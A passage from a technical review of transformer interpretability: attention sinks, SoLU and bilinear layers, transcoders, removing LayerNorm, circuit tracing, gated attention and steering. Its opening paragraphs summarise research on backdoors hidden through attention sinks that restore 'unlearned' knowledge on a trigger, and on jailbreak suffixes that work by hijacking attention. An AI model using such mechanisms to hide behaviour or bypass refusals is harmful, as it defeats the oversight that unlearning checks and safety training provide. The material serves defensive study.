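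Every copy of the repeated token gets the output that a first token would get. In a real prompt, other tokens come before the repetition, but their share of the attention can shrink as the copies accumulate. Almost any token in Llama 2 7B produces a massive activation when it comes first, so a long repetition can produce these activations at many later positions. Yona and colleagues found that other sequences can disrupt the sink mechanism in the same way. They also designed a targeted correction that fixed the failure without harming general performance, which is good evidence that the sink mechanism causes it. Their experiment doesn't show whether models with gated attention fail less often.

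Sinks can also help an attacker hide a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) studied backdoors in unlearning, the process of removing dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model. In ordinary tests, the altered models seemed to have forgotten the material, but they recovered it when the trigger appeared. The backdoor lasted better when it used the attention sink. Ordinary prompts may therefore not reveal whether unlearning worked in a model from an untrusted source. The experiments involved deliberate tampering, so they don't show that sinks make unlearning fail without it.

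Some adversarial suffixes, which are meaningless strings that an attacker adds to a harmful request, also work by capturing attention. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) studied them mainly in Gemma 2 2B, measuring how much each part of the prompt contributes to the attention output just before the model begins its reply. Successful suffixes contributed over 1.5 times as much as other added text, and the request contributed very little. Suffixes that worked on more requests tended to contribute more. Suppressing this contribution inside the model at least halved the attacks' success rate, with little loss of general ability.

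These suffixes resemble attention sinks only superficially, because a successful suffix adds a great deal to the attention output while a sink adds almost nothing. Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments support a link between captured attention and jailbreaks but give no reason to expect that removing sinks would stop this kind of attack.

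## Activation functions and the interpretability of neurons

Whether it makes sense to ask what a single neuron means depends on the activation function. Suppose a feed-forward block had none and computed only $W_2W_1x$. For any rotation $R$,

$$W_2W_1x = (W_2R^\top)(R\,W_1x)$$

Without an activation function, a developer could rotate the expanded vector in a feed-forward block and adjust the second matrix to match. Every neuron's value would change while the block's output stayed the same, so a researcher would learn little from the individual values. ReLU rules this out because it acts on each entry separately, which makes its effect depend on the axes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, call such axes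 a privileged basis. Feed-forward neurons have one, while the residual stream does not, except that the Adam optimizer introduces a preference for single coordinates.

Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested this by changing only the activation function of small autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct their input. One version applied tanh to each entry. The other applied it to the length of the whole vector and kept the direction:

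$$f(x) = \tanh(\|x\|)\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

The two functions agree exactly along the axes and differ elsewhere. The internal vectors tended to cluster around the axes with the entry-by-entry version and stayed spread out with the other. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reports an earlier experiment with a rotated privileged basis, in which the vectors lined up with the rotated axes. This is good evidence that the activation function causes the alignment, at least in small networks. But a cluster near an axis needn't correspond to anything a person would recognize, and Bird's preliminary results link the clustering to slightly worse reconstruction.

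Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, a property researchers call polysemanticity. Elhage and colleagues mention a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Most features are absent from most texts, so their directions can overlap without much harm, and representing the extra features lowers the loss.

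For example, a model could store three features in a vector with two entries, along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only one feature is present, its direction has a dot product of 1 with the stored vector, and the other two have −0.5. A ReLU removes the negative values, so the model recovers the feature perfectly. If the first two features occur together, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the model recovers each as 0.5 instead of 1. This error adds little to the average loss if they rarely occur together. But all three features change the first entry, so anyone who studies that entry alone will find it polysemantic.

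### SoLU

Elhage and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, tried to reduce superposition by designing a new activation function. GELU is close to $x\,\sigma(1.7x)$. They replaced the logistic function with softmax and called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \odot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

GELU acts on each neuron separately, but in SoLU each neuron's output also depends on the other neurons. Large values suppress small ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature with its own neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), stays almost the same, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size, from (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Training should therefore favour giving important features their own neurons.

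SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. This fits the superposition hypothesis, because a model that can store fewer features should predict text less well. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU restored performance. Elhage and colleagues trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each performed like an ordinary model within 5% of its size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

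To measure interpretability, some of the researchers judged 660 neurons, 60 from each of eleven models, without knowing which model each came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 text snippets that activated it strongly. They had one or two minutes to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

In models with up to 40 layers, the share of neurons with a quick explanation rose from about 35% to about 60%. At 64 layers it rose only from 33% to 42%, or from about 20 neurons to 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts that take longer to recognize, but they don't know. They tested a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU, and it scored about halfway between the other two versions, so SoLU accounts for only about half the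 gain at that size.

The new neurons were still useful to the researchers, who had made almost no progress on the early feed-forward layers of ordinary models. In the SoLU models, they found early neurons that each respond to the word "die" in only one language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). In a one-layer model, they found a neuron that responded to text in base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, and raised the probability of more such text.

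### How the extra LayerNorm lets features back in

LayerNorm's output doesn't depend on the overall size of its input, so LayerNorm can undo SoLU's suppression. The table shows how both steps change two vectors, leaving out LayerNorm's learned parameters.

| Step | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (4, 0, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| After SoLU | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06) |
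| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

SoLU leaves the spread-out vector one-sixth as long as the other vector. LayerNorm then gives both a length of 2, which in this case restores the spread-out vector exactly, so the next matrix receives it as if SoLU had never suppressed it.

The same is true in general of softmax's denominator, which divides every entry by the same number. LayerNorm (LN) cancels it:

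$$\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)\big) = \mathrm{LN}\big(x\odot e^{x}\big)$$

The exponential still favours large entries, but the shared denominator has no effect on the model's output. It changes only the values before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the researchers inspected.

One of the researchers checked for hidden features by sorting about a thousand text examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal, unblinded and limited to a single neuron, but Elhage and colleagues warn that someone who looks only at SoLU activations could miss important features and wrongly believe they understand the whole layer.

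The researchers later became more pessimistic about their measure as well. A neuron's strongest activations can share one meaning even when its weaker ones do not, especially when the design favours large activations. The rise from 35% to 60% therefore shows that an activation function can make neurons look easier to interpret without reducing capability, but it is much weaker evidence that people could understand more of the model's computation.

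SoLU appears to change a model's representations. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports an experiment that joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another through a learned connection. Joining a SoLU model to a GELU model raised the loss more than joining two GELU models. The models had only 9.4 and 13 million parameters, and the experiment did not measure interpretability.

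### Bilinear layers

A different approach doesn't rely on individual neurons at all. A bilinear layer is SwiGLU without the Swish function:

$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(W_{\text{gate}}x \odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

The quadratic formula that approximates SwiGLU when it amplifies outliers is exact for this layer. For any output direction, such as the one that raises the score for the digit 5, a symmetric matrix $Q$ with eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ gives the output:

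$$x^\top Q\,x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(v_i\cdot x)^2$$

The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the input patterns that matter most, and finding them requires no text or images. This method doesn't work for SwiGLU, because Swish multiplies each term by a factor that changes with the input, so no fixed matrix describes the layer.

Suppose that $x_1$ measures whether a negation such as "not" is present, $x_2$ measures negative sentiment such as "bad", and a single neuron multiplies $2x_1$ by $x_2$. Then

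$$y = 2x_1x_2 = x^\top\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}x = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12(x_1-x_2)^2$$

The eigenvalues are 1 and −1, with eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1). If only one feature is present, the input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) and the terms for the two eigenvectors cancel, since ½ − ½ = 0. If both are present, the output is 2 − 0 = 2. The weights alone show that the layer detects the combination. They also show a weakness, which is that the input (−1, −1) gives 2 as well, because a quadratic form can't distinguish $x$ from $-x$ unless the developer adds bias terms.

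Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, found a circuit like this in a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. It responds to a negation together with negative sentiment, and makes words such as "good" more likely to come next. Two eigenvalues stood out, 0.62 and −0.66, and the output predicted from their eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the circuit's actual activation. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge they picked this circuit as a good example.

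Their results on images are more systematic. In a one-layer classifier of handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors looked like pen strokes, such as the horizontal bar at the top of a 5. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%, and the top ones were similar across training runs. The eigenvectors also revealed overfitting in classifiers trained without added noise, which gave weight to stray pixels near the edge of the image. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear layers, also found that noise and weight decay during training made the features easier to interpret.

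Deep language models are harder to analyze because the output of a middle layer has no obvious direction to study. Pearce and colleagues took their directions from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors predicted most features with a correlation above 0.75. The result depended heavily on how long they trained the autoencoder. In one layer, sixteen times as much training raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error barely changed.

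### The cost of leaving out Swish

Abohwo and Mosen (2025), in *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function*, tried to keep the readable weights while improving performance. They apply this function, SQS, to the gate in place of Swish:

$$\mathrm{SQS}(z) = \frac{z - c\,\mathrm{sgn}(z)}{1+\lambda|z|}, \qquad c = 0.01,\; \lambda = 0.5$$

The function grows almost in proportion to $z$ near zero and then flattens towards ±2, which limits how large the product can become. The table gives final losses for gated layers. The first two columns come from Pearce and colleagues' six-layer story model, and the other two from Abohwo and Mosen's four-layer story model and two-layer digit classifier.

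| Function on the gate | Six layers, equal data | Six layers, equal time | Four layers | Digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (bilinear) | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.9065 | 0.143 |
| ReLU | 1.332 | 1.337 | 1.9021 | 0.131 |
| GELU | – | – | 1.9061 | 0.068 |
| Swish (SwiGLU) | 1.321 | 1.336 | 1.9042 | 0.073 |
| SQS | – | – | 1.9020 | 0.083 |

SQS had the lowest loss on stories, but the five functions differed by only 0.0045, and the model was just 128 entries wide. Unlike the image results, these losses weren't averaged over several runs, so their order may be due to chance. On digits, SQS clearly beat the bilinear layer but not GELU or SwiGLU.

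Using SQS also removes part of a bilinear layer's appeal, because the layer is no longer a quadratic form and its eigenvectors only approximate what it computes. The most important eigenvectors still closely matched those of a bilinear layer, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

The plain bilinear layer's loss was 1.2% higher than SwiGLU's with equal data, and nearly the same with equal training time. A gap of this size may be acceptable. NVIDIA chose squared ReLU for Nemotron 3, and in *Training nGPT* (2026), which tested models of up to 30 billion parameters, SwiGLU's training loss was up to 1% lower than squared ReLU's, but SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower. The bilinear comparison used models of about 30 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the gap stays small in large models.

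Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, TinyLlama. They gradually flattened the curve in Swish into a straight line, then continued training. After 400 million tokens in total, the loss was about 0.05 higher than for a copy that had kept Swish. This gap is slightly larger than the improvement Shazeer got by moving from ReLU to SwiGLU, but it was still shrinking, and Pearce and colleagues had tried only one schedule.

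### Comparing ReLU, GELU and SwiGLU

The most closely matched comparison of gated and ordinary layers uses tiny models. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained one-layer transformers with nearly equal parameter counts to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Networks usually solve this task with waves of particular frequencies, and earlier work had found individual neurons that respond to specific frequencies. Neurons in the gated models were less concentrated on single frequencies than in the ordinary ones. The waves were still there, but the researchers had to look at combinations of neurons to find them.

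Using GELU or Swish made no material difference to this result, so the multiplication seems to matter more for neurons than the exact shape of the activation function. This makes sense for bilinear layers, whose natural units are eigenvectors that can combine many neurons.

Other researchers expect gating to help. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), includes gated units among the designs that encourage a network to form separate subcircuits for different tasks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that gating may have let models hold more features without involving more neurons in each task. Neither group tested its idea against an ungated model. The disagreement remains open, since no study seems to have trained large language models that differ only in whether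 they use ReLU, GELU or SwiGLU and then compared how interpretable their neurons are.

One clear advantage of ReLU is that its inactive neurons output exactly zero, so a researcher can safely ignore them. In the image models in *Bug or Feature²*, 58–71% of GELU's inputs were negative, but only 1.5–8% of its outputs were exactly zero. Replacing GELU with ReLU and training for one more pass through the data raised the share of zero outputs to 58–74% and lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. However, the remaining neurons may be just as polysemantic as before, and the paper did not examine what they mean.

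A fair comparison of activation functions would also have to control for initialization. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found that the share of neurons with a single meaning peaked sharply when the initial bias was about −1, close to the lowest point of the GELU curve. Another function might need a different initial bias to reach a similar share.

### Do dictionaries make readable neurons unnecessary?

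A common reply is that researchers no longer need readable neurons because they can learn better units after training. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns a set of directions called a dictionary. A transcoder uses the same kind of dictionary to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. If these tools work equally well on any model, developers can choose the activation function for capability alone.

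The activation function still affects how well such tools fit. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) describes sparse replacement layers for Llama-3.2-3B, which uses SwiGLU. Replacements that also used a Swish gate had almost ten times lower error than those that used an ungated ReLU or GELU. A dictionary built around ReLU may therefore be a poor match for the models most developers now train.

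Neurons have also turned out to be better units of analysis than many researchers thought. Arora and colleagues looked for the smallest set of components in Llama 3.1 8B that could make a verb agree with its subject. They point out that earlier comparisons used the output of the feed-forward block, where the final matrix has already mixed the neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each neuron's influence, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the circuits were as small as those built from dictionary features.

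Individual neurons in this model can have a clear role. Arora and colleagues gave its chat version questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing one neuron's activation switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of their examples.

Transcoders may even be rediscovering the neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They first split each gated neuron into two features. The algebra of the negation example shows why, since a product of two projections $g\cdot x$ and $u\cdot x$ is a difference of two squares:

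$$(g\cdot x)(u\cdot x) = \tfrac14\big((u+g)\cdot x\big)^2 - \tfrac14\big((u-g)\cdot x\big)^2$$

When a SwiGLU neuron is strongly active, its output is approximately the product of its gate and linear projections, $(g \cdot x)(u \cdot x)$. This output is large and positive for inputs along $u+g$ and large and negative for inputs along $u-g$, so positive and negative activations can have different meanings. By contrast, roughly half the active transcoder features in late layers were near-copies of single neurons.

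The other features were less reliable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed. With dictionaries of about a million features, only 22,000 features appeared in both, close to the layer's count of 20,480 split neurons. About half of those shared features were near-copies of neurons. The researchers also compared how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input, and found a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. The near-copies alone also scored about 0.3, while all the remaining features together scored only about 0.05.

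Dictionaries still do better on rare and specific concepts. For 1,500 common two-word phrases, a transcoder had a feature that fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, single neurons matched 20.1% of the phrases. Having more neurons may therefore reduce the need for superposition, although the comparison is between finished models. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that neurons were about as clear as transcoder features when strongly active but less clear over their full range, the same problem that undermined the SoLU test.

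The main weakness of dictionaries for safety is that researchers fit them to a sample of data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists further problems, including features that never activate, duplicates, and single concepts split across several features. Gao and colleagues note that a dictionary only approximates the model, leaving part of each vector unexplained. A behaviour that depends on a rare trigger could fall in the unexplained part, especially if the trigger never appeared in the dictionary's training data.

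In principle, bilinear layers avoid this problem, because their weights determine the output for every possible input. Pearce and colleagues suggest that researchers might one day use them to prove limits on what a layer can do. But in deep models, their analysis relied on sparse autoencoders to choose the output directions, so it could miss a dangerous feature that the autoencoders had not learned.

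## Normalization, gates and tracing an output to its causes

If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, a safety team would want to trace that output to the components responsible, which takes more than knowing what the model's neurons or features mean. The residual stream seems to make this easy, because a token's final vector $r$ is the sum of its embedding and everything the attention heads and feed-forward blocks have added. To compute the score, or logit, of each possible next token, the model normalizes $r$ and takes the dot product of the result with that token's output vector $w$.

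Direct logit attribution splits the logit in the same way as the sum. With RMSNorm, and with the learned scale folded into $w$, each component $c$ gets one term:

$$\text{logit} = \frac{w\cdot r}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)} = \sum_c \frac{w\cdot c}{\mathrm{RMS}(r)}$$

The terms add up exactly, but they don't show what would happen if a component were removed, because removing it also changes $\mathrm{RMS}(r)$, which divides all the other terms. Suppose three components write to a stream with two entries, and the token's output vector is (1, 0). The final vector is (4, 4), so its root-mean-square size is 4 and the logit is 1.

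| Component | Output | Direct logit attribution | Actual effect on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 0.750 | 0.657 |
| B | (0, 4) | 0 | −0.414 |
| C | (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.151 |
| Sum | (4, 4) | 1.000 | 0.394 |

Component B gets no credit because it writes nothing in the token's direction, but removing it lowers the normalization divisor from 4 to 2.83 and raises the token's logit from 1 to 1.41.

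*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model with LayerNorm. For each attention head, it compared the attribution to the correct token's logit with the actual change in that logit after subtracting the head's output from the final vector. Across 1,000 texts, the average error was 49% of the average effect. Both the attribution and the actual change exclude any effect the head has through later blocks.

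### Attribution patching

Activation patching can measure those indirect effects. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies an activation from one run into the other, and checks how the answer changes. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the answer should be "John". If copying one head's output from the first run into the second shifts the second run's answer back towards "Mary", that head carries information about who gave the bag.

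Each test needs its own run of the model, which is slow when there are thousands of activations to test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all the effects at once from the gradient:

$$\Delta f \approx \nabla_a f\cdot(a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})$$

Here $f$ measures the answer, such as the difference between the logits for "Mary" and "John", and $a$ is the activation. The method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, however many activations a researcher tests. Nanda estimated that it would be about 30,000 times faster than activation patching at testing every head in GPT-2 XL at each position of a 100-token prompt.

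The gradient-based estimates were good for the outputs of individual heads but poor for the whole residual stream, and Nanda thought LayerNorm was part of the reason. Normalization discards a vector's length, so the gradient along the vector's own direction is zero. In an extreme case, the stream is (4, 0) in one run and (−4, 0) in the other. RMSNorm turns these into (1.41, 0) and (−1.41, 0), which are opposites, but the estimated change is zero.

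### Removing LayerNorm after training

Researchers usually hold the divisor at its value from the original run. Removing it from the model is a more thorough solution. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small with 500 million tokens of further training. Baroni and colleagues, who include Heimersheim, extended the method to all four GPT-2 sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters.

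The only nonlinear step in LayerNorm is dividing by the standard deviation $s$, which differs from token to token. They replaced it with a constant $\bar s$, the average over many tokens:

$$\mathrm{FakeLN}(h) = \gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\bar s}+\beta$$

Subtracting the mean is linear, so what remains of LayerNorm can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so Baroni and colleagues replaced them one at a time during fine-tuning. In GPT-2 Small, they began at step 20 with the LayerNorms in the feed-forward blocks, replacing one every two steps. They then replaced those at the inputs to the queries and keys, then those at the inputs to the values, and at step 104 the final LayerNorm. They continued training to step 300 so the model could adapt.

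The larger models were less stable, and their gradients sometimes exploded. Baroni and colleagues added a penalty that pushed the standard deviations at different positions closer together, and they kept updating each average until the replacement. According to the researchers' blog post, also titled *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, the runs used 0.3–1% as much data as the original training. The runs took between 1.5 GPU hours for the smallest model and 26 for the largest. The table gives losses on held-out web text. The control models had the same fine-tuning but kept LayerNorm.

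| Model | Layers | Steps | Control loss | Loss without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12 | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 24 | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 36 | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

In the three larger models, the increase in loss was smaller than the 0.041 reduction Shazeer got by replacing ReLU with SwiGLU. Longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the increase, though.

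The altered GPT-2 XL also fails badly on a few inputs. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original, but its mean loss was 130. Three of the 10,000 test texts caused the high mean. They contained characters such as form feeds and tabs that were missing from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. An ordinary final LayerNorm limits the logits by rescaling each vector, however large it is. The altered model divides by a constant instead, so an extreme vector can produce extreme logits. Such inputs are rare in ordinary text, but an attacker could look for them.

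### What became easier to trace

Direct logit attribution became exact in GPT-2 Small, with an error of 0.00%. This follows from the algebra, because removing a component doesn't change a constant normalization divisor. The change still helps researchers, because the error had been about half the size of the effects they wanted to measure.

Attribution patching was no more accurate on the altered GPT-2 Small than on the control. Baroni and colleagues compared its estimates with activation patching on 480 prompts like the one about John and Mary. They patched the whole residual stream, where attribution patching is known to work badly. They conclude that other nonlinearities, such as the softmax and the feed-forward blocks, cause most of the error. The test covers only one small model and one grammatical task, but it weakens the case that normalization causes the error.

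Removing LayerNorm also disabled the model's confidence neurons. These neurons, in the last feed-forward block, write mostly in directions perpendicular to the output vectors, so they hardly affect which token ranks first. They change the length of the final vector, and normalization then scales all the logits up or down together. If the only possible tokens have output vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), component B works this way, lowering the first token's probability from 94% to 88%.

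Fixing any of the three strongest confidence neurons at its average value raised the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the altered model. The altered model was also overconfident. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the gap between its confidence and its accuracy widened. Losing the effect of these neurons may matter less in bigger models, since they were about ten times weaker in GPT-2 XL than in GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the overconfidence is too large for these neurons to be the only cause.

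The first token's vector lost most of its unusual length. In GPT-2 Medium, that length normally grows from about 500 to 3,600 in layer 3, but without LayerNorm it stayed between about 300 and 500 throughout. The penalty on uneven standard deviations encouraged this, but the same change appeared in runs without the penalty. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30% of their attention fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%. Similarly, in matched ablations by Sun and colleagues, attention sinks remained after most of the peak activation was lost.

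### RMSNorm and larger models

GPT-2 dates from 2019, and most current open models use RMSNorm. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, removed RMSNorm during training from models with 1 to 30 million parameters, which also used SwiGLU. They blended RMSNorm with a fixed scaling:

$$\mathrm{TaperNorm}(h) = g\,\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} + (1-g)\,c\,\tilde\gamma\odot h$$

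The number $g$ starts at 1, which gives ordinary RMSNorm and keeps early training stable. It then falls gradually to 0 in all the affected layers together. When Kanavalau and colleagues removed every RMSNorm except the final one, the loss rose by 0.7–1.5%. But the resulting 30-million-parameter model generated text up to 18% faster, so developers could have a reason to remove normalization even if they don't care about interpretability.

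Also removing the final RMSNorm made training less stable, and the reason may help explain the overconfidence in the altered GPT-2 models. In the two-token example, the logits are 1 and −1. Without a final normalization, doubling the final vector would double the logits and raise the first token's probability from 88% to 98%. If that token is correct, the loss falls although the model has learned nothing new. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that whenever the correct token is already ahead, the gradient acts to increase the vector's size. They added a penalty that keeps this size near a fixed target. Baroni and colleagues' penalty makes vector sizes more even across positions but sets no target, so their models could still become more confident in this way. Neither group tested whether this growth causes the overconfidence.

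The choice between the two versions depends on what a researcher wants to trace. Keeping the final normalization is safer for training, but direct logit attribution stays inexact because its error comes from that layer. Removing only the internal normalization layers would mainly simplify the paths between components. Kanavalau and colleagues didn't test any interpretability methods.

They also applied their procedure to GPT-2. Their GPT-2 XL had a mean loss of 2.65 on The Pile even with every LayerNorm removed, so the failure on rare characters isn't inevitable. They say they haven't tested RMSNorm models with billions of parameters or the extreme activations common in modern language models. Such activations could be a serious obstacle, because a constant divisor can't work for both a token with an entry of 3,000 and the ordinary tokens around it.

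Baroni and colleagues started adapting their method to the Pythia models but ran out of time. They presented the work at a conference in April 2026 under a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and listed larger models as an open question. No study seems to have removed normalization from a current model with billions of parameters.

The GPT-2 results show that an architecture choice can be necessary for training and still be largely reversible afterwards. Reversing it produces a slightly different model, though. A safety team could study the new model in place of the original, but would have to check any finding on the model that people use.

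Other parts of the architecture may be adjustable too. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes each token attend to fewer others. After this training, five attention heads were enough to explain 80% of the influence between features, down from more than forty, and computing a graph of these influences took several minutes instead of several hours.

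### What circuit tracing holds constant

Most researchers leave the model as it is and treat its nonlinear parts as constants while they trace an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), an influential version of this approach from Anthropic, replaces the feed-forward blocks with transcoder features and adds back the transcoder's error so that the output for the prompt stays the same. It then freezes the attention weights and normalization divisors at their values for that prompt. This makes each feature's input a sum of contributions from earlier features, and researchers can draw those contributions as a graph leading from the prompt to the answer.

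The graph can leave out the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the option labelled B, but not to the reason for choosing it. The model had picked the right option through its attention weights, which the method takes as given. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs essentially useless in many such cases.

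Freezing the divisors also leaves predictions that become less accurate over more layers. When the researchers changed a feature, the frozen version predicted the direction of the effect fairly well one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. Over more layers, the predicted size of the effect could be badly wrong. The researchers suspect that the missing normalization is responsible. A good way to test this would be to use a model without LayerNorm, and Baroni and colleagues, who have such a model, suggest trying circuit methods on it.

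Later work has kept these simplifications. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoder graphs on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. *ADAG* (2026) traces individual neurons instead, but also freezes nonlinearities. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (August 2026) still treats normalization, attention and the feed-forward nonlinearities as constants.

### Gated attention

Gated attention adds one more factor to freeze. Once the attention weights are fixed, an ordinary head's output $o$ is linear in the values, so a researcher can divide it among the tokens that supplied them. A gate $g$ breaks this linearity because it varies with the input too. If both the gate and the output differ between two prompts, the difference in their product is

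$$\Delta(g\,o) = g\,\Delta o + o\,\Delta g + \Delta g\,\Delta o$$

A method that freezes the gate traces an output through the value being gated but not through the gate itself. Suppose an attention head always gathers a value of 2 that favours refusing, and its gate is 0.05 on harmless requests. On harmful requests, an earlier feature detects the danger and opens the gate to 0.9. The gate alone raises the head's contribution from 0.1 to 1.8. With the gate frozen, a graph for the harmful request would attribute the 1.8 to the tokens that supplied the value and none of it to the feature that detected the danger. A safety team could then misunderstand what triggers the refusal and how an attacker might prevent it.

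Gates should be easier to trace than attention weights. An attention score multiplies a query by a key, so explaining it requires pairs of features from two tokens. A gate depends on one token, and before the sigmoid it is a weighted sum of the entries in that token's normalized vector. Researchers could split this sum among earlier components as they split a logit, with the same error from normalization. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports a related measurement in a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. Its gates combine the current state with a stored earlier one. At the first step, the two states explained roughly equal shares of the variation in the gates' inputs, but by the sixth the current state explained 74%.

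The type of gate would affect how much work this takes. Qiu and colleagues also tested a smaller gate, which performed nearly as well as their preferred one. With the smaller gate, researchers would have to explain only one number for each head and token, instead of one for every entry of the head's output.

Gates may even make a head's contribution easier to see. When a head without a gate relies on a sink, its attention weights may make the first token look important when it isn't. A gate near zero shows directly that the head is contributing little. *What Layers When* (2025) uses gates as this kind of signal, adding them to the attention and feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.2-1B by fine-tuning and mapping their average values for each token and layer. The maps show where the model is active, but not what caused the gates to open.

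No published study seems to have traced circuits in a language model with gated attention outputs, although such gates are now common. Researchers could use Qiu and colleagues' matched models to test directly how gates affect tracing. They could build circuit graphs for a gated and an ungated model, change the same kinds of features in both, and compare how well the graphs predict the results.

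## How normalization and outliers affect activation steering

Developers can use a steering vector to change a model's behaviour without first tracing what causes it. To build a vector for refusal, a researcher runs the model on a set $P$ of harmful requests and a set $N$ of harmless ones, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} h_i - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N} h_j$$

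Whatever the two sets share should cancel. At run time, the developer adds the vector at the same layer with strength $\alpha$, so $h$ becomes $h+\alpha v$. A positive $\alpha$ makes refusal more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The method needs little data. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) used 128 requests of each kind.

An outlier dimension could distort the subtraction. Suppose a dimension averages 108 over the harmful requests and 100 over the harmless ones. The difference of 8 is small relative to the averages, but it would account for a quarter of the squared length of a steering vector of length 16. If RMSNorm's learned scale nearly removes that dimension before the next block, as it does for outlier dimensions in some models, that part of the vector would have little direct effect.

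### The same vector on two tokens

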